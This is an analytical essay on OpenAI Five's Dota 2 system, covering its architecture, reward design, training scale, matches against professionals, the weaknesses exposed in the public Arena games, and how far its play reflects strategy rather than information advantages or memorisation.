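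Dota 2 players constantly choose between gains now and gains later. When all five heroes group up to attack a tower, they stop collecting gold, but if one stays away to collect it, the other four are left to fight five opponents. Fights also depend on timing and aim. OpenAI Five did all this well enough to beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019.

### The network and its inputs

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report that the game runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. For each decision, the network received about 16,000 numbers from the game's programming interface instead of a picture of the screen. These numbers described up to 189 units, including each unit's position, health, speed and attack strength, along with spells,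 items and a coarse map. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing the screen in every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed.

The core of the network was a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries an internal state from one step to the next and so can retain information about things that are no longer visible. The LSTM held 84% of the network's 159 million parameters. Five copies of the network, with the same parameters, each controlled one hero. They received almost identical inputs, apart from a part that identified the hero, and each kept its own internal state. At every step, a copy picked an action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and a target if the action needed one. In the games against OG, a hero had about eight kinds of action available on average, or between 8,000 and 80,000 options counting all possible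 targets, depending on the hero.

### What the training rewarded

OpenAI's team drew up its list of rewards at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game, and changed little afterwards. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
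| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gained it |

Three adjustments followed. The program subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. It reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of game time, because stronger heroes collect far more late in the game and training would otherwise have neglected the opening. Finally, it mixed each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team's average $\bar\rho$:

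$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

OpenAI called $\tau$ "team spirit" and raised it during training from 0.3 to 1, the value at which only the team's total reward matters. A lower value makes it easier to link rewards to a hero's own actions, which helps the hero learn to fight.

These rewards limit how much the bots' behaviour reveals about strategy. Summed over the five heroes, destroying an outer tower earned a reward of 11.25, the same as collecting 1,875 gold. A policy that leaves gold uncollected to attack a tower may therefore be responding to these rewards, without having discovered that destroying towers helps win games. Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded only the final result. The policy learned much more slowly and played the opening less well, but it came to beat a hand-written program consistently and seemed to coordinate its fights late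 in the game. Some teamwork therefore emerges without the intermediate rewards. The hand-written program could beat only beginners, so the experiment does not show that professional-level strategy would emerge too.

### Training with PPO at a very large scale

OpenAI Five learned with PPO, without human games to imitate, and did not look ahead during play. Thousands of processors ran games and sent their data to the optimiser after every 34 seconds of play, without waiting for a game to end. The optimiser combined one to three million time steps into each batch. PPO normally makes several passes over a batch, but this training used each piece of data about once on average, because using data two or three times halved the speed of learning in small-scale tests.

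The optimiser adjusted the LSTM over stretches of only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, so longer-term consequences had to influence the policy through the value function. If the value estimate rises when a tower falls, then over many updates it also rises in situations that usually lead to a fallen tower. Earlier actions can therefore receive credit without the algorithm processing a whole game at once.

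In a fifth of its games, the policy played against older versions of itself. Each older version had a score that set how often it appeared, and the score fell whenever the current policy beat it. The policy therefore played most often against old versions that could still win. This was meant to prevent the cycling and forgetting described in the matching pennies example.

The entropy bonus played a smaller part than in the small games. OpenAI lowered its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001, well below the values that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues, although the numbers are not directly comparable because the rewards and the number of actions differ. OpenAI relied heavily on other sources of variety. It drew random teams of heroes for every training game and randomised their starting strength and items. It also randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that rewards the team that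 kills it. Early in training the heroes always lost to Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough to win, the policy had learned to stay away. With random health, some early attacks succeeded. This training relied on human knowledge of what was worth exploring, even though it used no human games here.

### How skill rose with compute

By the time of the match with OG, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. The figure counts only the machines that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the policy had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota.

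Berner and colleagues tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a player acting at random scored 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points meant winning 80% of games. Their hand-written program scored about 105 and the version that beat OG scored 254, a gap of about eighteen such leads. The rating climbed quickly to about 200 and more slowly after that. Berner and colleagues think the fast start is partly due to the scale, because learning to beat bad players consistently is easier.

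Results against human players follow the same trend, although the conditions also changed. The compute figures for 2018 come from OpenAI's (2018) report on the August match.

| Date | Petaflop/s-days | Opponents | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 11 | Staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same five heroes on both sides, extra couriers |
| 5 August 2018 | 35 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 18 heroes, extra couriers |
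| 13 April 2019 | 770 | OG | 2–0 | 17 heroes, one courier per team |

After two defeats by top players later that August, OpenAI kept training the same policy and attributed its later success to eight times more compute. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the August one. But the team had also doubled the size of the LSTM days after the defeats, taking the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, according to Berner and colleagues' log. The two policies also played those games on the newest version of Dota, which only the newer policy had trained on. Compute was clearly necessary, but the record does not isolate its effect, and a later run from scratch overtook the champion-beating version with about a fifth of the total compute.

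### The match against OG

OG lost the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. Vazquez (2019) reported in *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers* that the first game went back and forth for most of its length. The second was one-sided. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reported that the bots were taking barracks after 17 minutes.

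OG was no longer the strongest team in the world. Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking had it in eleventh place, but thought this hardly mattered, because programs that reach semi-professional level tend to reach professional level with more training. OpenAI Five's private results support this view, since it won all ten games it played against three other professional teams between October 2018 and February 2019.

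Ten wins and then two more are good evidence that the bots were strong against professionals who had had little time to study them, but they are less evidence of how exploitable the bots were. N0tail, one of OG's players, said after the match that OG would certainly take one game out of five and would win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty. Those fifty games were never played, so his claim remains a professional's guess, but a short match cannot show whether opponents would learn to beat the bots with more practice.

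### Decisions outside the policy

Several decisions that human players treat as part of strategy did not come from the learned policy. Hand-written scripts handled four of them:

- which items to buy, following a fixed list for each hero
- which of a hero's spells to improve as it gained levels, again in a fixed order
- which items to keep ready for use and which to store
- how to move the courier, the unit that brings items from the shop to the heroes

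The scripts made the policy's problem easier but also limited its play. Human players often change their purchases to counter the other team, but OpenAI Five could not. Berner and colleagues believed that the policy would have played better if it had controlled these choices, but they left the scripts in place because the program was already winning. They had handed other decisions to the policy during the project, including *buyback* in December 2018. Buyback lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game immediately, and the policy's early buybacks attracted attention in the first game against OG.

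OpenAI also simplified the game. The policy could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and the match excluded a few items that let one player control several units at once. In a small-scale test of early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%, so Berner and colleagues expected a larger pool to need only modestly more training. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the policy's play with the new heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players. It did not reach professional level in time for the match, and OpenAI had not yet found out why.

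The small pool also made it possible to choose heroes by calculation. In professional Dota the teams take turns picking heroes, and OpenAI describes this draft as one of the game's hardest parts. Training used random teams, so the policy never learned to draft. It did have an extra output that estimated its probability of winning, and at the start of a game this estimate depends mainly on the two line-ups. With 17 heroes there are

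$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5} = 6188 \times 792 = 4{,}900{,}896$$

ways to choose two teams, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all in advance. A separate program then worked backwards from the finished line-ups, assuming that each side would always make the pick that was best for it. This method is called *minimax*, and it is a form of test-time search. OpenAI Five as a whole was therefore not purely model-free: it looked ahead in the draft, using the draft's exact rules, and stopped looking ahead once play began.

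The draft could greatly affect OpenAI Five's chance of winning. In the August 2018 match, its predicted chance was 95% after the first draft, although human observers thought the teams were about even. When the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the bots in the third game, the prediction was 2.9%, and the bots lost. In the first game against OG, the prediction rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after just OG's first pick. These predictions are for games in which OpenAI Five plays both sides, so they are not reliable odds against people, who play some heroes very differently. The drafting method also favored heroes the bots played well. For example, it gave Earthshaker a low value because the policy handled the geometry of one of that hero's spells badly.

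Drafting does not explain all the wins. In five of the ten private games against professionals, the teams played line-ups fixed in advance or the same heroes on both sides, and OpenAI Five won all five.

### Reaction time, information and team fights

OpenAI calculated that its early bots reacted in about 80 milliseconds. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, explained the calculation in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). A surprising event happens on average 1.5 frames before a bot's next observation, and the bot can respond one frame later. At 33 milliseconds per frame, that comes to 82.5 milliseconds.

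The final version reacted more slowly, taking five to eight frames, or 217 milliseconds on average, to respond to new information. The game kept running while the network computed, so each action was based on the previous observation. Berner and colleagues cite a human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, but they admit that good data on professional Dota players are hard to find. Their figure comes from a controlled experiment on first-year medical students. Professionals may be faster than students, but people also need longer in a real fight, where they have to work out what has happened and choose a response. OpenAI Five's delay stayed the same however complicated the situation was. The 33-millisecond difference is therefore a poor estimate of its advantage, which was probably larger during a fight.

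In July 2018, OpenAI raised the bots' reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, saw no change in how they played, and concluded that their strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. This is the closest thing in the record to a direct test of the reflex explanation, and its result counts against it. But the observation was informal. OpenAI published no win rates for the two settings and did not slow the bots to clearly below human speed. By the OG match, Irpan thought the bots looked like a player with very good mechanics rather than superhuman ones.

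The advantage in information was larger than the advantage in speed. OpenAI Five received the details of every visible unit 7.5 times per second, without having to click for them. A comment collected in the writer Gwern's notes on the 2018 matches described this as human-like reaction time combined with superhuman information processing. The inputs included every visible unit's health over the last 16 steps and an estimate of when incoming projectiles would land. Berner and colleagues did not think these differences biased the comparison with humans much, but they did not measure the effect. Irpan had argued in 2017 that the computer's edge in Dota comes from precise movement and from knowing health "down to a single hit point", rather than from actions per minute.

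Human players are often cautious when their hero is low on health, but the bots attacked anyway when the risk was worth it. Berner and colleagues saw this as a finely tuned understanding of the game. But exact information can look like good judgement, because deciding when to attack is much easier for a player who knows exactly how much damage each side can do in the next two seconds than for one who has to estimate it.

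Shared information also made coordination easier for OpenAI Five than for human teammates, who have to talk and who see different parts of the action. The final version pooled part of the processed input across all five copies of the network at every step. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large team fights, where shared information and simultaneous timing help most. This makes it hard to credit the bots' teamwork entirely to strategic skill, although choosing when to start such a fight is still a strategic decision.

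### Weak last-hitting and professional-style objectives

One early observation does not fit the view that the bots won by mechanical skill. In June 2018 the commentator Blitz estimated that OpenAI Five was about as good as the median player at *last-hitting*, which means landing the final blow on a creep. A hero gets gold for a creep only this way, and it requires precise timing. OpenAI reported that the bots were still beating teams far above the median, and that their choice of objectives matched a common professional strategy.

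If the estimate was right, the early version must have won by something other than precision in this part of the game, though it may still have been very precise in fights. The estimate was one commentator's impression of a few test matches, mostly against amateurs. The rewards for towers are a simple explanation for the bots' priorities, although nothing on the list rewarded them for giving up their own safe lane to contest the enemy's.

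### The horizon experiment

Berner and colleagues tested directly whether the policy could learn from distant consequences. They define the reward horizon as

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. A reward that arrives after time $t$ counts for about $e^{-t/H}$ of its full value. They took a skilled policy trained with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with various other horizons. Then they measured how often each new version beat the policy they had started from. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller toward the end. They concluded that the training could assign credit over that length of time.

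Lengthening the horizon gave distant rewards much more weight. A reward ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its value with a three-minute horizon, 19% with a six-minute horizon, and 43% with a twelve-minute horizon. The experiment shows that the learner used this additional signal, although many researchers in 2018 had expected that a standard algorithm could not.

The experiment with a longer horizon supports the claim that training can find behaviour with distant benefits, but it doesn't show that the policy looks minutes ahead when it acts. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* had already argued that whether the network itself plans is a separate question. For example, if towers matter later in the game, training with a long horizon would strengthen a fixed habit of protecting them, and the policy would win more often without representing any future event. The longer horizon also gives the final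 victory more weight relative to the many small rewards for gold and experience, so some of the improvement may have come from training on a goal closer to winning.

### Reading future attacks from the internal state

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) reasoned that if the policy was following a plan, the LSTM's internal state should contain information about it. They trained small additional networks, called *probes*, to use that state to predict future events, including the destruction of each enemy building, kills and deaths, where a hero would go, and the final result.

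For a building, the probe's target was 1 just before the building fell and was multiplied by $1 - 1/900$ for each earlier step. The target was therefore about 0.78 if the building fell 30 seconds later, about 0.47 if it fell 90 seconds later, and 0 if it never fell. The training data came in 34-second slices, and many of the events being predicted happened after the slice ended. In those cases the probe's own prediction at the end of the slice served as the target, just as a value function learns from its later estimates. The win-probability output influenced the policy's training very slightly, and the building probes did not influence it.

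In 1,000 self-play games, probes that read a policy's states made correct predictions earlier when the policy had more training. Raiman and colleagues concluded that the policy planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before OpenAI Five was about to complete it. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower near OG's base, then dropped the prediction when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

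These results show that the internal state contains information about what will happen, and that training increased the amount. But an action can be predictable without being planned. A human spectator who sees five healthy heroes walking toward a damaged tower can also predict the attack. The internal state summarizes the same situation, so a probe can learn what the policy usually does next, even if the policy picks each action without considering the future.

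The probes' success with enemy attacks makes this alternative more plausible. Raiman and colleagues also trained them to predict when opponents would destroy the bots' own buildings. These predictions kept improving until the end of training, while predictions of the bots' own attacks peaked much earlier. The bots were not planning to lose these buildings, so the method also picks up forecasts of events the bots do not intend, and it cannot distinguish those forecasts from intentions.

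Stronger evidence would need two more tests, neither of which Raiman and colleagues report. One is to train the same probes on the raw inputs and check whether probes trained on the internal state predict the future any better. The other is to change the part of the state that seems to encode an attack on one tower and see whether the heroes go to a different one. Other researchers later made this kind of change in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

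The win probabilities are narrower evidence of strategic skill because they show only how OpenAI Five judged who was ahead. Its estimate in the first OG game fell after it lost three heroes about five minutes in, and reached 95% at around 18 minutes, some 20 minutes before the game ended. When Berner and colleagues replayed that game to policies from a separate training run, their estimates approached OpenAI Five's as training went on. Judging who is ahead is part of strategic skill, but human spectators can learn to do it without being able to play at that level.

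Raiman and colleagues also found some evidence against pure memorisation. The network represents each item and action as a list of learned numbers. Early in training, these lists were all about equally different from one another, but the lists for items and actions with similar functions became more alike over time. This similarity can let the network apply what it has learned about one item or action to another. The researchers chose pairs they already knew to be similar, so the result shows that the network captured some of the game's structure, but not how much it relied on that structure.

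### Changes in playing style

The bots' style changed greatly during training. Early versions looked for big team fights and neglected gathering resources. They won in under 20 minutes if they got ahead, but if their opponents avoided the early fights, the bots fell behind and could not recover. Later versions gave more resources to their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They used team fights to press an advantage and avoided fighting when they were behind.

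This last change is the most direct evidence of strategic competence, because the same policy acted differently depending on the state of the game. It also makes the style harder to explain as a single trick that happened to work. However, Berner and colleagues based the description on comments from human players and warned that the style was hard to analyse rigorously. A network could also learn a rule as simple as "fight when ahead, gather when behind" without reasoning about the future.

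OpenAI Five's well-known high-pressure style came partly from the rules OpenAI had set. In the August 2018 match, each hero had its own scripted courier, which the other team could not kill. The couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI attributed the style to this rule. The policy had adapted well to the game it was given, but its constant pressure was not purely a discovery about Dota.

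The final version still used its resources more readily than people do. It cast powerful spells with long recharge times when a human would have saved them for a better opportunity, and it bought heroes back early. According to Player.One, Brockman said that the bots generally favoured tactics with short-term gains, whereas human teams planned for the long term. This fits poorly with OpenAI's claims about long horizons. Using resources so readily may be a weakness, or human players may save too much. The wins over OG don't show which, because a policy that fought better and had better information could have won despite some waste.

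## Dota 2: public games, known weaknesses and changed rules

OG had no time to study the bots between its two defeats, but five days later OpenAI gave the public that chance. From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could register for OpenAI Five Arena and play against the bots or alongside them. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its older one-on-one bot, and it wanted to find out how far this was also true of OpenAI Five.

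Arena resembled a test with a trained exploiter, except that people looked for the weaknesses. OpenAI froze the policy, so the bots couldn't learn from their losses, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that teams kept repeating whatever had worked. Players also shared the weaknesses they found on Reddit and Discord, according to ONE Esports. The search was still tiny by machine learning standards. Even at 45 minutes each, the competitive games add up to 227 days of play, which OpenAI Five's training generated in under four minutes.

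### The win rate and the winning streak

OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues explain that these wins include every game the human team abandoned, and that the bots never abandon games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 games, some as soon as they saw an unfavourable draft. Without those games, the bots won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Since people mostly quit when they are losing, the true win rate probably lies between the two.

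Exploitability depends only on how the bots do against the best possible opponent, so neither percentage measures it. If a method beat the bots every time but teams used it in only ten of the 7,257 games, the bots could still have won 99.9% of their games while being as exploitable as the game allows. The average Arena team played only two or three games, too few to develop and test such a method.

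The repeated wins are therefore more informative. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten of these, which ONE Esports described as a streak. If every team had the same 1% chance in every game, a run of ten wins would happen about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A team has to win at least 74% of its games to have a 5% chance of winning ten in a row, so this team had very probably found a way of playing that beat the bots most of the time.

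If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, a 74% win rate against OpenAI Five earns an average of 0.48 points per game. If perfect play by both sides would average about zero, a best response to OpenAI Five would gain at least 0.48 points per game. The average Arena team lost 0.98 points per finished game.

Press reports disagree about the shorter streaks, but few teams could have had one. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. A single win might come from a good plan, a strong performance or a lucky fight. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported a 24% win rate for teams with at least one win, but this figure is biased upwards because it leaves out equally good teams that happened to lose every time.

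The bots lost more often as the games went on, either because people got better at beating them or because better players joined. The first human win came after about 459 games, and only three teams had won by the thousandth. The bots lost about 0.3% of the first thousand games and about 0.6% of the rest.

The winners were also very strong players. According to GamesBeat, 115 people beat the bots, with an average matchmaking rating of 6,500. OpenAI put 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Greg Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easily executed exploits found in hand-written game bots, and the ratings support this.

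### Avoiding the team fight

The first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, in a 45-minute game with a kill score of 34–24. Alpha Red evidently did plenty of fighting. The team with the ten-game streak avoided fights instead, and ONE Esports described its method:

- The players *split-pushed*, which means attacking buildings in one lane while the opponents are elsewhere, and stayed away from group battles.
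- They killed the bots' creeps before these could reach the human base. Dota makes buildings much harder to destroy when attackers arrive without creeps, so the bots' attacks on the base stalled.
- They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to hit buildings and get away.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings and rushed the Ancient, the main building, once it was exposed. The bots reacted too slowly to defend it.

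Split-pushing is a standard plan in human Dota, especially for a team that expects to lose fights. Carrying it out against OpenAI Five took great skill, but because the plan itself was ordinary, the weakness is stronger evidence that the system lacked strategic competence. A player who understood why towers and fights matter should have noticed that the fights had stopped and the Ancient was in danger.

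Self-play may explain why the policy never learned this. If both sides in a training game tend to fight as a group, the policy rarely meets an opponent that avoids group fights. Berner and colleagues noticed at one stage of training that their bots tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. To break the habit, they assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving, although a later experiment found little benefit.

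Training against copies of themselves may also have made the bots too cautious about their best plan, a push by all five bots. In a Reddit Q&A during Arena, archived by Gwern, an OpenAI team member said such a push was far more dangerous than the same push by humans. The policy greatly undervalued it against people because it had only faced copies that could defend equally well.

### Scripts and missing inputs

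Some of the weaknesses had little to do with what the policy had learned. Brockman, quoted by ONE Esports, called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he counted invisibility among the many aspects of the game that the bots could still learn.

The agent's trouble with Fissure is harder to interpret. Fissure, a spell of the hero Earthshaker, raises a long ridge of rock that no one can walk through. Berner and colleagues say that their agent had trouble with its geometry. In the Reddit session, a commenter suggested that the programming interface did not give the bots the ridge's location, so they could only discover it when their path changed unexpectedly. They similarly walked into Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, and left once they were losing health. An OpenAI researcher agreed and said that the team had failed to pass on some of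 the available information.

The bots may have had some information about such spells, since the final list of inputs includes a coarse grid of area spells in effect near the hero. But a human who could barely see the ridge would also handle it badly, so this weakness is poor evidence about strategy.

Other failures occurred even though the bots had the information they needed. One Reddit user who had watched humans beat the bots thought that they reacted only to what they could see. When the enemy team disappears from view, a human player suspects an ambush or sets a trap, but the bots seemed to do neither. The network received each hidden enemy hero's last known state and the time since it was last seen. OpenAI's researcher replied that the bots' behaviour was hard to map onto human reasoning, and that they had learned to counter the strategies that came up in their own training.

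The bots were also worse than OpenAI expected at using wards, items that reveal part of the map. They sometimes dropped four in the same place. OpenAI's team suspected that the bots were making room for more valuable items, because a script that the policy didn't control kept buying wards. If so, the apparent incompetence came from the script and the learned policy together.

### Unusual play against the 2017 bot

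Unusual play had already defeated an OpenAI Dota bot in August 2017. The bot, which played a one-on-one form of the game, won two of three games against Pajkatt, a professional. Pajkatt won the other by buying an early magic wand, an item that collects charges when the opponent casts spells and uses those charges to heal its owner. According to OpenAI, Pajkatt tempted the bot into a fight and then healed. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand because OpenAI's list of purchases for training games did not include one.

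OpenAI added the wand to the list and continued the self-play. By Thursday the bot beat Sumail, a top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail noticed that it now cast spells from outside the opponent's view, which stops the wand from collecting a charge. OpenAI's team had not known this rule. Self-play had fixed the weakness and produced a tactic that nobody had asked for, but only after the wand was included in training.

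One strategy from the same week was aimed at copies of the bot. A new version lost a lot of health at the start of its games, and OpenAI's team considered going back to an older one. They then worked out that the bot was using itself as bait to make other bots attack. The team used Monday's version for the opening moments and the new version for the rest until more self-play taught the bot to counter the bait and the habit disappeared.

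OpenAI also let visitors at the tournament try anything they liked against the bot. In more than 1,000 games they found three ways to win:

| Method | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Pulling creeps | The player repeatedly lured the bot's new creeps away until dozens were following, and the bot's undefended tower eventually fell |
| Early speed | Two cheap items made the player faster than the bot at the start, which allowed a quick first kill |
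| Early spells | Very skilled players landed three to five hits with one spell in quick succession |

The last of these three is just better play. Pulling creeps takes more patience than skill, and it puts the bot in a situation that no copy of itself would create. OpenAI thought more training could fix all three, but also wrote that a five-player bot would have to handle "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

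Some of what the bot learned also applied outside self-play. A semi-professional tester learned a strategy from the bot and used it to surprise Arteezy, a top player, when the two played each other.

### Defeats by professionals in August 2018

The two losses at The International in August 2018 were part of a longer run. Berner and colleagues' list of matches also includes three private games against Team Secret, a professional team, two weeks earlier:

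| Date | Opponent | Couriers | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August | Team Secret | Several per team | Won | 17:00 |
| 9 August | Team Secret | Several per team | Lost | 48:46 |
| 9 August | Team Secret | Several per team | Lost | 38:55 |
| 22 August | paiN Gaming | One per team | Lost | 52:29 |
| 23 August | Chinese all-star team | One per team | Lost | 45:44 |

OpenAI said at the time that it did not blame the switch to a single courier for the tournament losses. The Team Secret games support this, because the bots lost two of them under the old, easier rule. Game length also seems to have mattered, since the only win was very fast and every loss lasted well over half an hour. At The International, the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes, but their chances then fell.

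Observers of the tournament games described weaknesses in the bots' strategy. WIN.gg thought the bots fought well but were poor at ambushing enemies and collecting resources. The Wire noted that the five heroes seemed reluctant to split up, although the map is so large that a team needs to spread out to keep an advantage. The Arena team exploited this tendency eight months later. More training had made it much harder to exploit but had not removed it.

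In the last days before the tournament, OpenAI's researchers felt the bots were probably still weaker than the best humans and kept changing the learning rate by hand, hoping for a surprising improvement. They later decided that human intuition under time pressure was a bad way to choose such settings.

After the defeats, OpenAI trained for much longer and gave the network more memory and better inputs. By October, the bots had won games of more than 48 minutes against Team Lithium, so they no longer depended on a fast start, although Lithium may have been an easier opponent. OpenAI kept most of the scripts it had partly blamed for the losses. The bots learned to swap items between their active and reserve slots about as well as the script did, but training became unstable shortly before the OG match and OpenAI went back to the script.

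### Variety built into training

Pajkatt's win showed that a human can beat the bot by doing something its training left out. The team tried to prevent such gaps in OpenAI Five by varying its training games. They deleted random items from each hero's scripted shopping list and inserted others that people buy for that hero in human games. This was the system's only use of human game data. They also varied the order in which heroes improved their spells.

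The random items were meant to make the policy robust against opponents who bought different items, and Berner and colleagues report that it played well against the wide variety people chose. They also point out a flaw in the method. A team with random items is usually weaker than one with a carefully chosen set. The policy therefore mostly faced unusual items when they did little for the opponent, whereas a human who buys an unusual item normally has a plan for it.

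This randomisation widens the range of situations the policy handles reliably. It provides little evidence of transfer, because the policy was trained with the varied items and line-ups. The Arena team's strategy fell outside that range even though it consisted of familiar actions, such as attacking towers and killing creeps.

### The hero-pool experiment

The bots played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so it is also unclear whether their skill would extend to the others. Berner and colleagues trained separate policies from scratch with pools of different sizes, up to 80 heroes, and drew two random teams from the pool for each training game. The policy with 80 heroes needed about 25% more training than the one with 17 to reach the same ratings.

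This is limited evidence of general skill. To compare the policies fairly, the researchers evaluated them all with only the five heroes in the smallest pool. The result therefore shows that learning about many other heroes did not much slow down learning about those five, but it does not show how well the policy played the others. The experiment also covered only very early training, and Berner and colleagues warn that the slowdown could become worse later.

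OpenAI's larger attempt to expand the hero pool, which fell short of professional level, suggests that it might. In the Reddit session, a team member said that most of the new heroes quickly reached a rating of roughly 3,000 to 5,000, and took this as a sign that the policy was reusing what it had learned. By OpenAI's figures, that range runs from slightly above the median player to about the 95th percentile. Another team member reported fast progress with heroes the policy had never seen, but called the evidence anecdotal. All these policies trained with the new heroes, so the good results show fast learning rather than immediate transfer.

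The size of the hero pool matters for the dispute about memorisation. A Reddit commenter calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 different teams, while the full roster allows 167,549,733. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice come to about 500 million games at 45 minutes each, or more than 100 games for each of the 4.9 million possible match-ups between two teams from 17 heroes, if spread evenly. With all 117 heroes there would be about $2 \times 10^{16}$ match-ups, far too many to practise each one even once. A policy for the full game would therefore have to generalise across line-ups, but the policy that beat OG could have learned a good deal about each one separately. There is no proof that it did, and Raiman and colleagues found that similar items and actions came to have similar representations, which suggests some generalisation, but success with 17 heroes cannot rule out memorisation.

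### New game versions and surgery

Valve, which makes Dota 2, regularly changes the rules, the map and the strengths of heroes and items. OpenAI also kept changing its own program. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been far too expensive, so OpenAI developed a technique called *surgery*, which modifies a trained network to fit the new conditions and then continues its training. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months.

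When the game itself stays the same and only the network changes, surgery aims to leave the bots' behaviour exactly as it was. Suppose $E(s)$ is the list of numbers that describes game situation $s$ to the old policy $\pi$, and $\hat{E}(s)$ is a longer list for the new policy $\hat{\pi}$. The requirement is

$$\hat{\pi}(\hat{E}(s)) = \pi(E(s)) \quad \text{for all } s.$$

When OpenAI added an input, such as the time until the next wave of neutral monsters appears, it connected the input to the network with weights of zero, so the input had no effect at first. If the information was useful, training moved the weights away from zero. To widen a layer, OpenAI gave the new units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. This method doesn't work for the LSTM because its outputs feed back into it, so when OpenAI doubled the LSTM's size, it used random weights small enough not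 to reduce the bots' rating noticeably.

When the rules of the game change, no adjustment to the network can guarantee the same level of play. OpenAI therefore often phased in such changes, gradually raising the share of training games that used them from none to all. A change made all at once could do lasting damage. When the policy first took over buyback decisions from a script, it handled them less well than the script had. Because both teams in the training games then misused buyback, the policy began to adapt its whole strategy to games played that way.

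When Dota was updated, Berner and colleagues could often just install the new version and continue training, because the old policy still played well enough to adapt smoothly. This is the best available sign that the policy could tolerate changed rules without retraining, but they report no win rates from before the additional training. David Farhi of OpenAI said in the Reddit session that the bots' understanding would fall "a little further behind" with each update, which was one reason not to keep them available to the public. Both descriptions suggest a gradual loss of skill rather than a sudden collapse, but the updates left most of the game unchanged.

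OpenAI moved to the game version used against OG eight days before the match. At the average rate of 250 years of play per day, the policy could practise for 2,000 years in that time. Its success under the new rules is therefore evidence about the training method, not about whether skill transfers to changed rules. A human professional can change plans in the next game after reading that a tower is now weaker, but the frozen policy could not take written rule changes as input.

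### Human teammates

Playing alongside people was a clearer case of transfer, because OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates. After the OG match, OpenAI showed a game in which people and bots played on the same team. OpenAI had considered such a match for The International in 2018 but assumed that the bots would need special training. It was surprised at how well they played without any. ONE Esports counted 34,466 cooperative games in Arena.

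Self-play does not guarantee that an agent will play well with unfamiliar teammates, because copies of the agent can settle on conventions that a stranger does not share. Some features of training may have helped. The random line-ups forced each hero to work with many different combinations, and the reward in the final stage depended on the whole team's results.

Even so, the evidence is thin. OpenAI reported that testers felt supported by the bots and enjoyed the games, but it gave no figures for how much weaker a mixed team was than five bots. The commentator Sheever said that a bot sacrificed itself to help, as if thinking "I'm sure she knows what she's doing", when she did not. Such support is appealing but risky, because training only with expert copies of itself does not teach a policy that a teammate might be making a mistake.

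### Rerun

After Arena, OpenAI trained a second policy, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, network and program. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifth of the computation used to train OpenAI Five. When OpenAI stopped training it, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving.

The same method could therefore produce a much stronger policy than the one that beat the world champions. Rerun had not even reached all of OpenAI Five's final settings. Its reward horizon was six minutes instead of fourteen, although longer horizons had helped in the earlier experiment. Berner and colleagues concluded that repeated surgery, though convenient, had kept OpenAI Five below the level that training from scratch could reach.

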